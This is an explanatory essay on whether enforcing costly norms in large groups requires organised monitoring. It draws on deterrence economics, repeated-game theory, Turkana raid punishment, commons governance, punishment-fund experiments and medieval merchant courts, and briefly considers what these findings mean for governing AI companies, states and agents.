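# Does enforcing norms at large scale require monitoring, and what does that mean for governing AI?

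## The question, and when a rule is kept

A norm is a rule that people expect one another to follow, whether or not it is a law. Some norms need no enforcement. A driver gains nothing by taking the wrong side of the road, so hardly anyone does. Other norms require a sacrifice, such as repaying a loan, working for a day on a shared well, or declaring income to the tax office. People have a reason to break these norms if they can still benefit from what others contribute, so groups have to enforce them.

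Enforcing a norm takes several kinds of work. Monitoring means finding out whether a rule was broken and by whom. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on a rule-breaker, from gossip and exclusion to fines and force. Record-keeping means storing who did or owes what in a form that others can consult later. Somebody also has to judge whether the conduct was a breach. Enforcement capacity is the ability to do all of this.

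In a small group, the same people notice, remember and punish violations, mostly without realising they are doing so. Neighbours see the broken fence, remember whose it is, and stop lending tools to its owner. Acemoglu and Wolitzky observe in *Sustaining Cooperation* that the threat of exclusion works well where members can see each other's behaviour accurately, and that large groups know much less about what any one person did in the past. States divide the work among police, courts, tax offices and archives. Did large societies need that apparatus to keep their norms, and will the institutions that govern advanced AI need something like it?

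People who answer yes often treat three claims as one. The necessity claim is that large groups cannot enforce costly norms without organised monitoring, meaning monitoring by people or bodies whose job it is. A single large society that enforced such norms for generations without organised monitoring would refute this claim. The scaling claim is that the amount of monitoring a group needs grows with its size and with what members can gain by cheating. Ten thousand people who each watch a neighbour might satisfy this claim, since it doesn't specify who does the monitoring. The help claim is only that more monitoring brings more compliance, other things equal.

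There is plenty of evidence for the claim that monitoring helps, but it is easy to mistake for evidence that monitoring is necessary. If a city hires more police and robberies fall, we learn that monitoring helped, but not what would happen in a city with no police. The opposite mistake is to reject the scaling claim because groups without police or chiefs sometimes punish cowards and deserters, as the Turkana herders of East Africa do after raids.

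### The deterrence condition

Take a person who cares only about their own gain. Let g be what they get by breaking a rule. Let p be the probability that someone detects the breach and a sanction follows, and let S be the size of that sanction, in the same units as g. The person keeps the rule when

p × S ≥ g.

A trader who can make 100 by selling short weight, and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, stays honest if the penalty is at least 400.

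The reasoning comes from the economist Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974; first published 1968). Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where Y is the offender's income including the proceeds, f is the punishment in money terms and U turns income into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, U is a straight line and the expression reduces to Y − pf. The offence is then worthwhile only if its proceeds exceed honest earnings by more than pf, which is the condition above with f in place of S. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. The condition leaves out conscience, so it describes only the people a group has to deter, not the many who would keep the rule anyway.

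Since only the product of p and S matters to a risk-neutral offender, there is an obvious way to save money. Detection is expensive: by the figures that Becker cites, American governments spent over $4 billion in 1965 on police, criminal courts and corrections. Becker adds up the loss to society as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O,

where O is the number of offences, D the net damage they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term the social cost of the punishments themselves (b is about zero for fines, which merely move money, and above one for prison). If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously.

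Becker did not think this settled the matter. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the severity of punishment, so a rare, severe penalty deters them less than a common, mild one. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive, so harsher penalties can make conviction less likely.

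### When the sanction is lost cooperation

Much of ordinary life runs without fines. What a cheat loses is future dealings, and game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice over and over. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives the standard condition. Cooperation holds if, for every player,

d ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (v − v₀).

Here d is the one-time gain from cheating, v is what the player earns per period while cooperation lasts, and v₀ is what they earn per period after it collapses. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next period is worth today. The fraction δ/(1 − δ) is the present value of receiving 1 in every later period. With δ = 0.9 it equals 9, so a player stays honest as long as the gain from cheating is no more than nine times the per-period loss that would follow. The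 right-hand side corresponds to S, and p does not appear because the model assumes that everyone sees everything, which makes p equal to 1.

The number of players does not appear in the condition either. Wolitzky points out that, with perfect monitoring, there is no obvious reason why cooperation should be harder in a larger group. So if size makes norms hard to enforce, it does so mainly by making it harder for players to know what others have done.

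### A village and a town

Suppose that each person can keep track of the history of 150 others. This figure is an assumption for illustration, and the argument doesn't depend on its exact value. In a village of 150, any partner you deal with almost certainly knows whether you have cheated before. In a town of 10,000, a partner drawn at random has a 150 in 10,000, or 1.5%, chance of knowing your history. If only partners who know your history sanction you, the probability of a sanction, p, falls from about 1 in the village to 0.015 in the town. The size of the sanction, S, must then rise about 67-fold to deter the same temptation, for example from a loss of 10 to a loss of roughly 670.

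Biologists reach the same conclusion using models of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* uses q for the probability of knowing another individual's reputation, so a cheat who meets a cooperator receives help with probability 1 − q. If helping costs the helper c and is worth b to the recipient, two cooperators each earn b − c and the cheat expects (1 − q)b, so cooperation does at least as well when q ≥ c/b. With q at 1.5%, help has to be worth about 67 times what it costs, and few favours are worth that much.

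In real towns, p is higher than the calculation assumes, because people go back to the same baker, gossip, and ask around before lending money. But when the sanction is exclusion, S can never exceed what membership is worth. A group that outgrows its members' memories therefore can't keep increasing S to make up for a lower p, and has to find some way to raise p again.

### Whether the group can do without the information

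Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows nothing beyond their own experience. It does so through contagion. Everyone cooperates until someone cheats them, and from then on they cheat everybody, so a first act of cheating spreads through the population and eventually hurts whoever started it. This requires no organisation or records, and members don't even need to know each other's names. Read literally, the result refutes the claim that enforcing norms at large scale requires monitoring.

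That refutation is fragile. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, allowed for the possibility that a few players never cooperate. Under a fairly mild assumption about how many such players there are, cooperation among anonymous players becomes impossible in large groups. Letting players recognise one another does not help much. Splitting into smaller groups may help, but it sacrifices some of the gains from trade.

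Mistakes do similar damage. Suppose that each period the group learns only whether anybody broke the rule. If people never break it by accident, this signal can keep a group of any size following the rule, because a single breach triggers it. But if each person slips 1% of the time, a group of ten gets through a period without a slip about 90% of the time, and a group of ten thousand essentially never does. In the larger group, the signal is triggered nearly every period anyway, so a deliberate breach almost never changes what the group learns.

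Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They measure a society's information by its channel capacity C, roughly the most that a public signal can reveal about what individuals did. If (1 − δ)N/C is large, where N is the number of players and δ is their patience, everyone behaves almost as if there were no future interactions. For a given level of patience, the information required therefore grows in proportion to the size of the group. Going from 150 people to 10,000 multiplies it by about 67, the same factor as before. Random audits, which reveal the conduct of a few individuals exactly and leave the rest unobserved, are close to the best use of limited information.

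The same paper has a harsher result about collective punishment, in which everyone suffers when too many people misbehave. It can work in a large group only if the members' patience rises exponentially with their number, so in practice it cannot work. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales instead of threatening a price war. It can search rule-breakers' sugar shacks, impound their syrup, fine them and eventually seize their farms.

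The theorem supports the scaling claim well, as far as mathematics can support a claim about people, but it is weaker support for the claim that monitoring is necessary. Wolitzky notes that the information condition is much easier to meet where each person observes their own trading partner, because the total amount of observation then grows automatically with the population. But the knowledge is then spread across thousands of people, and someone has to bring it together, though the theorem does not require a state to do it.

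### Error, cost and the problem of who punishes

The simple condition also assumes that only people who break the rule are punished. Let e be the probability that a person who kept the rule is punished anyway. Keeping the rule then reduces a person's risk of punishment only from p to e, so the condition becomes (p − e) × S ≥ g. In the village, with p near 1 and e at 1%, the required sanction hardly changes. In the town, with p at 1.5% and the same 1% error, S has to be 200 times g, and an innocent person can expect to lose twice g through false accusations. Heavy penalties therefore become a worse substitute for detection as monitoring gets less accurate, and when p equals e, no sanction deters anyone.

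Someone also has to enforce the rule. Confronting a cheat takes time and may invite revenge, while everyone benefits from the cheat's better behaviour. Suppose a confrontation leaves the person who undertakes it 5 units worse off and brings a town of 10,000 people a total benefit of 1,000 units, shared equally. The punisher's own share is only 0.1 units, so each person would rather leave the confrontation to somebody else. This temptation to let others enforce the rule is called the second-order free-rider problem, to distinguish it from the first-order temptation to break the rule. Threatening to punish those who fail to punish only repeats the problem, since someone has to carry out that threat too.

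The usefulness of eBay's central record of ratings depended on people's willingness to add to it. A buyer who leaves a bad rating warns strangers but gains nothing. Wolitzky recounts research that found strong signs of retaliation in transactions from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers still rated each other. Sellers tended to post their ratings just after the buyer had, especially when both ratings were negative, so a cheated buyer had reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers in this way, probably because of fears of retaliation.

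### Certainty against severity

If the deterrence condition described people exactly, doubling the penalty would deter them as much as doubling the chance of detection. Criminologists have tested this for decades, and it does not seem to hold. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2017) reviews the research and concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters much more than the severity of the punishment. Nagin specifies apprehension because the evidence for certainty is almost entirely about arrest. Punishment also requires prosecution, conviction and a sentence, each with its own probability.

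The studies of severity that Nagin finds most convincing mostly show that harsher penalties have little or no deterrent effect. In Florida the expected penalty jumps at age 18, when offenders move from juvenile to adult courts, yet Lee and McCrary found no detectable drop in offending at that age. Harsher federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. California's three-strikes law did deter some crime, since people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, but the cost of locking people up for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit. Nagin infers that longer sentences have diminishing returns. Some penalty is necessary, and short sentences seem to deter more than none, but adding years to an already long sentence deters little additional crime.

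The best evidence on detection comes from sudden changes in policing that were not caused by changes in crime. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crime rose sharply, while fraud, which patrols do little to prevent, was less affected. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, roughly doubling patrols at the worst locations cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), reviewing the economic literature in *Criminal Deterrence*, similarly find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment.

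The cleanest test of p alone may also come from Denmark, where expanding the DNA database made the offenders added to it easier to identify if they offended again, without putting more police on the street. In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø found that registration cut reoffending within the following year by up to 42%, and estimated that a 1% higher probability of detection reduces crime by more than 2%.

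Becker's explanation for why certainty matters more was that offenders like risk. Nagin offers another, which fits small groups as well as courts. Someone who is arrested can lose their job and their family's respect whatever the judge later decides, so a large part of S comes with detection.

There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. Project HOPE, a Hawaiian probation scheme, applied the certainty principle in nearly pure form by answering violations with immediate but short jail terms, and *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* (2024) acknowledges negative evidence about the model. The value of p is also hard to establish in practice. Arnold Ventures, an American foundation, reports that police often clear fewer than 15% of property crimes, which would require a penalty of nearly seven times the gain. Nagin objects to estimating p from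 such figures because they leave out the crimes that nobody attempted when the risk looked too high. The research also concerns individuals, many of them young, and a company with a legal department may weigh a large fine more coolly than a teenager weighs a prison term. Even so, the findings count against relying on the 67-fold sanction in the town. A group that can no longer see what its members do would do better to restore monitoring.

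### Why AI raises the question

Rules about AI may bind companies, states or AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and an enforcer would have to observe each of them differently. A company that trains advanced models has staff, accounts and premises that an auditor can inspect. A state can refuse the auditor entry, and any agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, which announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, would depend on what each could see of the other. Companies and states are few and know one another well, but they can hide their conduct and may gain a great deal from a breach. AI agents could become as numerous as the people in the town, or far more so. It may also be unclear what counts as a sanction for a program whose operator can delete it, copy it or restart it under another name. Wolitzky describes a similar problem on trading platforms,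 where a seller with a ruined reputation can rejoin under a new name and so can never be left worse off than a newcomer.

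## Enforcement by peers and by paid enforcers

The best evidence that a large group can enforce a costly norm without a state comes from the Turkana, livestock herders in northern Kenya. They number at least half a million and have no central political authority of their own. They raid neighbouring peoples for cattle, sometimes in parties of several hundred, and each man has about a 1% chance of dying in such a raid. A man who hides behind the others avoids much of that risk, and his side is hardly less likely to win.

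Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 recent raids. The raiders were neither kin nor everyday companions. *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011), a news summary of the research, reports from interviews with 118 men that at least one man ran off before the raid began in 43% of raids, and at least one performed badly enough to deserve punishment in 45%. Because these are percentages of raids, not of men, nearly all of the several hundred raiders may still have done their part.

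Nobody among the Turkana has the job of watching warriors. The men who fight beside a coward notice when he hides, because it endangers them. Back home they tell his age-mates, a close group of men born within four to seven years of one another who herd, raid and attend gatherings together. The age-mates discuss the case, and if they agree that he deserves punishment, they may tie him to a tree and beat him, or make him slaughter an animal for them. Some offenders receive only criticism.

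Turkana men have reasons to join a raid besides fear of a beating. *Intergroup conflict*, a review of research on fighting between groups, reports that the Turkana also win over reluctant men by promising them an enticing share of the spoils. Critics of the 2011 study argue that the punishers are protecting themselves from comrades who put them in danger, and that raiding is a way to gain status. These objections concern people's motives, and even if the critics are right, witnesses still detect the breach and the community still punishes it.

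The Turkana may not be typical. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, men in small-scale societies usually join raids voluntarily and often drop out beforehand. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) cites an anthropological survey which found that peers very rarely punish free-riders in small-scale societies. The Turkana therefore show that this kind of enforcement is possible at a large scale, but not that it is common.

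### Why the age-mates bother to punish

The Turkana whom Mathew interviewed expected a coward to be more willing to help a man later if that man had not beaten him. Each age-mate would therefore do better to leave the beating to the others, which is the second-order free-rider problem.

Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, tested whether the Turkana also have norms about punishing. She told Turkana adults stories about fictional warriors. In one, Losike sees a man hide during a raid and tells his age-mates, and he and his age-mates beat the man. In another, Etabo sees the same thing and does nothing. Listeners said whether the warrior had acted wrongly, whether they would criticise him, whether they would help him if they met him on the road, and whether they would let him marry their daughter. The 70 people who heard both stories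 disapproved of Etabo far more than of Losike. Other listeners disapproved even more strongly of a warrior who had a coward beaten too severely, or who accused a man who had fought well.

The appendix to Mathew's study describes further versions that changed who carried out the punishment. It made almost no difference to listeners whether the man who called the age-mates together had seen the cowardice himself or only heard about it. But most objected if he beat the coward without consulting anyone, or if a different age group stepped in after the coward's own had refused to act. So a man can start a case on second-hand information, but he has to persuade the age-mates before punishing the coward. This requirement probably also prevents some false accusations.

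These norms offer a way out of the endless regress of punishing those who fail to punish. The Turkana respond to a man who tolerates cowardice much as they respond to a coward, so they need no separate arrangement for each level of punishment. However, the evidence is limited to opinions about fictional characters, and Mathew found no reported case in which anyone directly punished a man for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to detect, or that subtler consequences may be enough because joining in a beating is a much smaller sacrifice than fighting.

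Researchers disagree about how norms like these arise. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* reviews the theory that they spread through competition between groups, because groups that enforce useful norms do better. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue instead that modest punishment can produce a great deal of cooperation without such competition.

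### Hunts, weirs and battles

*Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* (Boyd and Richerson, 2022) collects historical and archaeological evidence that hunter-gatherers often worked together in the hundreds, so cooperation at this scale may not be limited to herders with large stocks of cattle. In 1771 a traveller near the Coppermine River in northern Canada saw between 350 and 600 people using a driveline, a long row of stone markers that steers caribou towards the hunters. Each year the Yurok of California built a wooden weir across the Klamath River to catch salmon. Several hundred men cut the timber and about 70 built the weir, and after ten days they took it down so that the remaining fish could swim upstream. In south-eastern Australia, 800 to 1,000 people gathered at the best sites for trapping eels.

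Cooperation on this scale is hard to explain by self-interest alone, because of the second-order free-rider problem. For warfare, Boyd and Richerson cite an estimate that the problem begins at about three dozen fighters. For tasks that demand less of each person, groups can be larger before the problem becomes serious.

Boyd and Richerson have much better evidence of how many people took part than of how anyone enforced participation. An archaeologist can estimate from the length of a stone wall roughly how many people built it, but not what happened to those who stayed in camp. Some of these projects may have needed little enforcement. Before rifles, people hunting caribou alone with bows usually failed, so a family that needed about 30 hides a year had a strong reason to join the drive. In the net hunts of the Congo Basin, each net's owner keeps the animals caught in it. Boyd and Richerson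 also acknowledge that they looked for cases where they expected to find large-scale cooperation, rather than choosing them at random.

Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2022), in *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*, point to several other supports for cooperation, including reputation, exchange partnerships and risk-sharing arrangements. So we can't conclude that people were punishing one another just because hundreds of them cooperated without a state.

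### What peer enforcement depends on

The Turkana can enforce their norm against running from a raid because a man who runs does so in front of the people he endangers. They know who he is and which age group is responsible for him, and that group shares the work of punishing him. The norm covers half a million people, but nobody has to keep track of them all, because a few people see each breach. Wolitzky noted that in this situation the total amount of observation grows automatically with the population.

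The Turkana case is therefore strong evidence against the claim that large groups can never enforce costly norms without organised monitoring. It does not refute the narrower claim that large groups need organised monitoring for breaches that nobody, or only strangers, would otherwise see. For example, a herder who hides ten goats from a levy puts no one next to him in danger. Travellers who buy watered milk from a trader may never find out, and if they do, they won't know whom to tell.

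The economist Jeffrey Carpenter tried to separate the effects of group size and visibility in a laboratory experiment, *Punishing Free-Riders* (2007). Players in larger groups punished about as much as players in smaller ones and contributed no less to the common fund. Contributions fell when Carpenter limited how well players could monitor one another. Even his larger groups were far smaller than a town, but the result fits the argument that a group loses mainly information as it grows.

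Villages that share a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal often face breaches that are easier to hide than desertion. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared many such communities in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In those that lasted, the monitors were either users themselves or people accountable to the users, and penalties started small and rose for serious or repeated offences. Some of the monitoring took almost no extra effort. Where farmers take turns to draw water, the next farmer in line is already waiting and will notice if the one before him takes too long. Other communities paid guards. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) later reviewed 91 studies relevant to the principles Ostrom drew from her cases and found the principles well supported. Ostrom's cases show that people can organise monitoring without a state, and that even fairly small communities often found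 it worth paying for.

### Paying the enforcer in advance

In peer punishment, individuals decide after a breach whether to punish the offender themselves. In pool punishment, members pay an enforcer beforehand, as taxpayers pay for a police force. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) describes a 2010 model of both by Sigmund and colleagues.

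In the model, people choose whether to join a shared project or stand aside for a small, secure income. Those who join can contribute to the project or take their share of what it produces without contributing. They can also pay a fee towards an enforcer, but they must decide before they know whether anyone will cheat. The enforcer then fines those who did not contribute.

Suppose everyone contributes and pays the fee. A member who stops paying but keeps contributing saves the fee and incurs no fine. Others copy him until the enforcement fund runs out of money, and then members can gain by cheating again. The arrangement is stable only if the enforcer also fines people who contribute but don't pay the fee. As long as that fine is larger than the fee, nobody gains by withholding payment. The regress ends here too, because the same fee funds both kinds of fine, so members have no further duty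 to punish that they could shirk.

With a paid enforcer, Sigmund and colleagues wrote, "efficiency is traded for stability". Peer punishment costs nothing in a year when nobody offends, but the enforcer's fee is due every year. If members can no longer save money by withholding the fee, they keep paying for an enforcer who may have nothing to do.

### Would people choose to be policed?

In an earlier experiment, *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose in every round between a group that allowed peer punishment and one that did not. At first only about a third chose the group with punishment. By the end of 30 rounds, nearly everyone had seen free-riders ruin the other group and had moved to the one with punishment, where they contributed almost all they had.

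Traulsen and colleagues then tested both kinds of punishment with 20 groups of five players. In each round a player could take €0.40 and stand aside, or join in and decide whether to put €0.50 into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and divided among the participants. Punishing someone directly cost €0.50 and took €1.00 from the target. A player could instead pay €0.50 in advance to a fund that the experimenters called the "police", and everyone who had failed to contribute then lost €1.00 for each player who had paid. Six groups had only peer punishment in the main game, six had only the police and eight had both. For the first 10 of the 25 rounds, the punishments applied only to players who had not contributed. For the last 15, they also applied to players who contributed but did not punish or pay for the police.

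In the groups with only the police fund, few players paid into it until non-payers could be fined, and then most paid. In the groups with both options, a majority paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and direct punishment almost disappeared.

By that stage players had little choice, although the paper's title describes this as a preference. When the other four members of a group had paid, a player who withheld the €0.50 fee lost €4.00. Traulsen and colleagues write that the players were trapping one another. The police fund was also poor value. If everyone contributes and nobody pays for punishment, each player earns €1.05 per round. In the groups with only the police fund, fining the non-payers lowered the average by about a third, to roughly €0.51, not much more than the €0.40 for standing aside. The experimenters deliberately made the fund expensive to see whether people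 would choose the stable option over the efficient one, so the size of this loss is weak evidence about real police forces.

### Getting a fund started, and keeping it honest

Fining non-payers may not be necessary if people can see that an enforcer exists before they decide whether to cheat. Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014), in *Sanctions as honest signals*, added opportunists to the Sigmund model. These players never pay the fee, and they contribute only when someone else has paid for an enforcer. The population settles at a mixture in which the share of opportunists is approximately

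x = [γ / (rc − c)]^(1/(n − 1)),

where γ is the fee, rc − c is what each person gains when everyone contributes, and n is the size of the group. With a fee of 0.7, a gain of 2 and groups of five, about 77% of people are opportunists. The other 23% pay, and that is enough to give 73% of groups an enforcer and full cooperation. But the model assumes that one person's fee can pay for an enforcer who fines everybody in the group. That is plausible in a group of five but not in a town, where a single taxpayer can't fund the police.

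Larger populations also make it harder to start a punishment fund. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) models an infinitely large population. The first few people willing to pay for punishment never prosper, because they are surrounded by free-riders and punishing so many costs too much. Fining non-payers keeps an established fund going but does not help to create one. In the model, a reward fund can help create one by paying a bonus to those who support punishment. The reward fund disappears once nearly everyone pays for punishment.

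People may also come to rely on a few enforcers gradually, starting from differences between group members. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that groups tacitly left punishing to their strongest member, even when that member lost money by it. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, ran an experiment in which players could give their power to punish to someone else. Ordinary peer punishment failed to stop free-riding, but groups sustained cooperation when contributors who did not want to punish gave their power to members who did. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* describes arrangements between peer and paid enforcement, in which third parties organise punishment but share little or none of the burden, and discusses the Turkana in relation to them.

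Someone has to decide whom a punishment fund should punish first. Ozono and colleagues put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a common project, plus nine more that they could give to a punishment fund. When each token in the fund removed only one token from an offender, money for punishment was scarce, and groups cooperated most if the fund was used first against players who hadn't paid into it and then against free-riders on the project. Punishing the free-riders first, which seems more natural, used up the money before any could be spent on punishing the non-payers, and support for the fund fell. When each token removed three tokens from an offender, the order no longer mattered.

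In another version of the experiment, the fund punished only people who failed to support it and ignored the common project. Players supported it generously, so fining non-payers can sustain an enforcer whether or not it does anything useful. But these players cooperated on the project much less than players whose fund punished non-payers first and free-riders second, and they earned less than groups whose fund punished free-riders first. Punishing non-payers first also left more money unspent. Ozono and colleagues point out that historical enforcers, such as headmen and kings, could keep any surplus and so might have preferred whatever system left them the most.

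### Authorities who live off the group

Vilela Mendes and Aguirre (2009), in *Cooperation, punishment, emergence of government and the tragedy of authorities*, model the whole sequence, from a small group to a large one with a government. Their population contains reciprocators, who work and punish shirkers, and self-interested people, who shirk as much as they can get away with. The chance that reciprocators punish a shirker falls as the population N grows:

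p(N) = √[(1 + k) / (1 + kN/N₀)],

where N₀ is the starting population, 20 in their simulations, and k sets how quickly monitoring declines. If k is 1, growth from 20 people to 2,000 cuts p from 1 to about 0.14.

In Vilela Mendes and Aguirre's simulation, reciprocators limit shirking while the group is small. As the group prospers and grows, shirkers become harder to punish. Their numbers rise and they work less, until production falls so far that the group collapses. The researchers then run the simulation again, adding authorities once reciprocators fall below half of the population. These authorities produce nothing and only monitor and punish. If they can't exceed 20% of the population, the group recovers and remains prosperous.

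Without the 20% limit, the authorities destroy the group. They receive a share of what others produce, and once shirking has stopped they have almost no work to do, so they do better than anyone else and multiply. Eventually too few producers are left to support them. Much the same happens if their number stays limited but they can raise the share each one takes. Vilela Mendes and Aguirre call this the tragedy of authorities.

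The model's assumptions do much of the work. A full-time shirker's expected loss from punishment is

4 × p(N) × R + 11 × A,

where R and A are the shares of reciprocators and authorities in the population, and 4 and 11 are the severities that Vilela Mendes and Aguirre chose. With 70% reciprocators in the original group of 20, the loss is 2.8. In a group of 2,000 with the same share, it is only about 0.4. Authorities who make up a fifth of the population add 2.2 whatever the size of the group, because p(N) does not apply to them. The simulation thus assumes that peers lose track of people as the group grows and that officials don't. It shows what would follow if that were true, but gives no reason to think that it is.

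The collapse also depends on the assumption that nobody can dismiss or resist the authorities, though members of real groups sometimes can. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* discusses the anthropologist Boehm's argument that certain small-scale societies stayed fairly equal because other members restrained ambitious individuals. Boehm regarded the ability to organise such resistance as a major human innovation. The model does not show whether a society of thousands could still resist its enforcers once they were organised and its other members were not.

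### From five players to a society

The Sigmund model shows that self-interested people could end up supporting a police force without anyone planning it, and the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues shows that real people can follow that path within 25 rounds. Neither shows that early states arose this way. A conqueror who imposed taxes and fined those who didn't pay would produce the same stable outcome without anyone volunteering. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2021), in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, emphasise another possible route, in which people changed the rules by which they traded and worked together so that self-interested individuals could go on cooperating as societies grew.

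The laboratory evidence on punishment is also weaker than the number of experiments suggests. According to the review *Punishment*, most studies that found more cooperation when people could punish did not let the targets retaliate. A meta-analysis covering 18 societies found that punishment increased cooperation more in rich, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. It also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

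The players also grew up with police. In many experiments they use peer punishment badly, and often punish those who enforce the rules. Mathew suggests that informal norms about how to punish may decay where central institutions take over punishment. If so, these experiments underestimate how well peer enforcement worked before there were states, and the behavior of people who have relied on police all their lives may not show why anyone first wanted police.

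The most serious limitation for the question of monitoring is that the experimenters usually do the monitoring themselves. In the games of Traulsen and Ozono, the system records every contribution and payment exactly, at no cost to the players, and charges the right people. The games test whether people will pay for sanctions when detection is free and certain. A town that wanted to run the same scheme would have to find out who had shirked and would need a reliable list of who had paid.

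## What record-keeping added

A list of who has paid lets a collector who has never met the townspeople tell who hasn't. Memory can't do this, because it fades and helps only the people who remember and those they talk to. Any number of strangers can consult the same entry in a register, even years later.

In the town of 10,000, only 1.5% of partners knew a cheat's history, so the sanction had to be about 67 times the gain. Suppose the town opens a register of complaints. If victims report half of all cheating, and half of the traders check the register before a deal, a cheat's next partner knows about the breach with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a sanction of four times the gain is enough. These figures are invented, but they show that a register is useless if victims don't report or traders don't check it, because it doesn't detect cheating by itself.

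Cooperation also depends on what the record contains. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) modelled a very large population whose members meet at random and know only each other's records. If a record lists only its holder's actions, a trader who breaks a bargain to punish a known cheat gets the same entry as if he had cheated, and his later partners will treat him as a cheat too. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, such records can sustain full cooperation only for certain payoffs. For other payoffs, the only equilibrium that passes the researchers' stability tests is one where everyone always cheats.

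The problem disappears if the record also includes how the partner behaved in the same deal. Later partners can then tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one without needing the partner's whole history. Cooperation is possible as long as people expect to keep trading for a long time and the records contain few errors. Clark and colleagues point out that Airbnb users can look up the feedback a partner left about past partners, whereas eBay users get no information about how those past partners behaved.

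### Experiments with notes

*Recordkeeping alters economic history by promoting reciprocity* (Basu, Dickhaut and colleagues, 2009) tested whether records change how people treat each other. Participants played a trust game, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenters multiply it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A trustee earns most in any one round by keeping everything, and an investor who expects that will send nothing. Participants played ten rounds with either one partner or five, and only some could keep records.

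When exchange was complex, records helped players remember past dealings. This helped them build reputations and coordinate their decisions, and made dealing with strangers much less risky. Because the experimenters controlled who could keep records, the result is evidence that records caused the difference. In historical cases, communities might keep better books because they already trust each other. However, the players had only five partners, far fewer than a trader meets in a town, and the experiment mainly shows what happens when people can supplement their memory.

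Another trust game produced the opposite result. In *An experimental analysis of the effect of recordkeeping over direct reciprocity*, 64 undergraduates played in fixed pairs, at first without notes. One group could then keep notes. Investors in that group began to send less, while investors in the control group sent more. Trustees also returned less once there were notes. The proposed explanation is that people who had been cooperating out of goodwill took the notes as a sign of distrust.

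With a single partner there isn't much to forget, so notes add little information to offset that drawback. The experiment is small, but it is evidence against the claim that more monitoring always brings more compliance. We can't infer much from it about a town, where without a record people often know nothing about the other person.

### A court that could not force anyone to pay

A register might even replace force. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how merchants from distant cities could trust one another at the medieval fairs of Champagne, in northern France, when no state could pursue a debtor across Europe. In their model, two honest traders each earn 1 from a deal, and a trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1. Traders rarely meet the same partner again, but they share a judge. Each deal goes through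 the following steps.

Before trading, each merchant can pay a fee Q to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments. They then trade. A merchant who asked beforehand and was cheated can pay C to bring a complaint, and the judge orders the cheat to pay damages J, which costs the cheat f(J). The judge cannot force the cheat to pay. If the cheat refuses, the judge records the refusal and reports it to anyone who asks, and nobody trades honestly with that merchant again.

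Honest trade is stable if

(1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ α − 1, and J ≥ C.

As before, δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. The damages must cost the cheat at least α − 1, his gain from cheating, but no more than his future trade is worth, or he would rather be blacklisted than pay. The victim must also recover at least the cost of complaining. With δ = 0.9, a fee of 0.1 and α = 3, damages that cost the cheat between 2 and 8.1 will work.

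The model also deals with the second-order free-rider problem. Unlike a buyer who leaves a bad rating on eBay, a merchant in this model gains by complaining, because he receives the damages. He pays for the enquiry because if he doesn't, he can't complain, and his partner will know he didn't ask and will cheat him. So each merchant helps with enforcement for his own benefit. In equilibrium nobody cheats, the judge hears no complaints, and the system costs only the fees for enquiries.

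All this assumes that the judge can establish who cheated and that a blacklisted merchant can't return under another name. The judge must also be honest. Milgrom, North and Weingast find that the prospect of losing future fees can deter a judge from demanding bribes.

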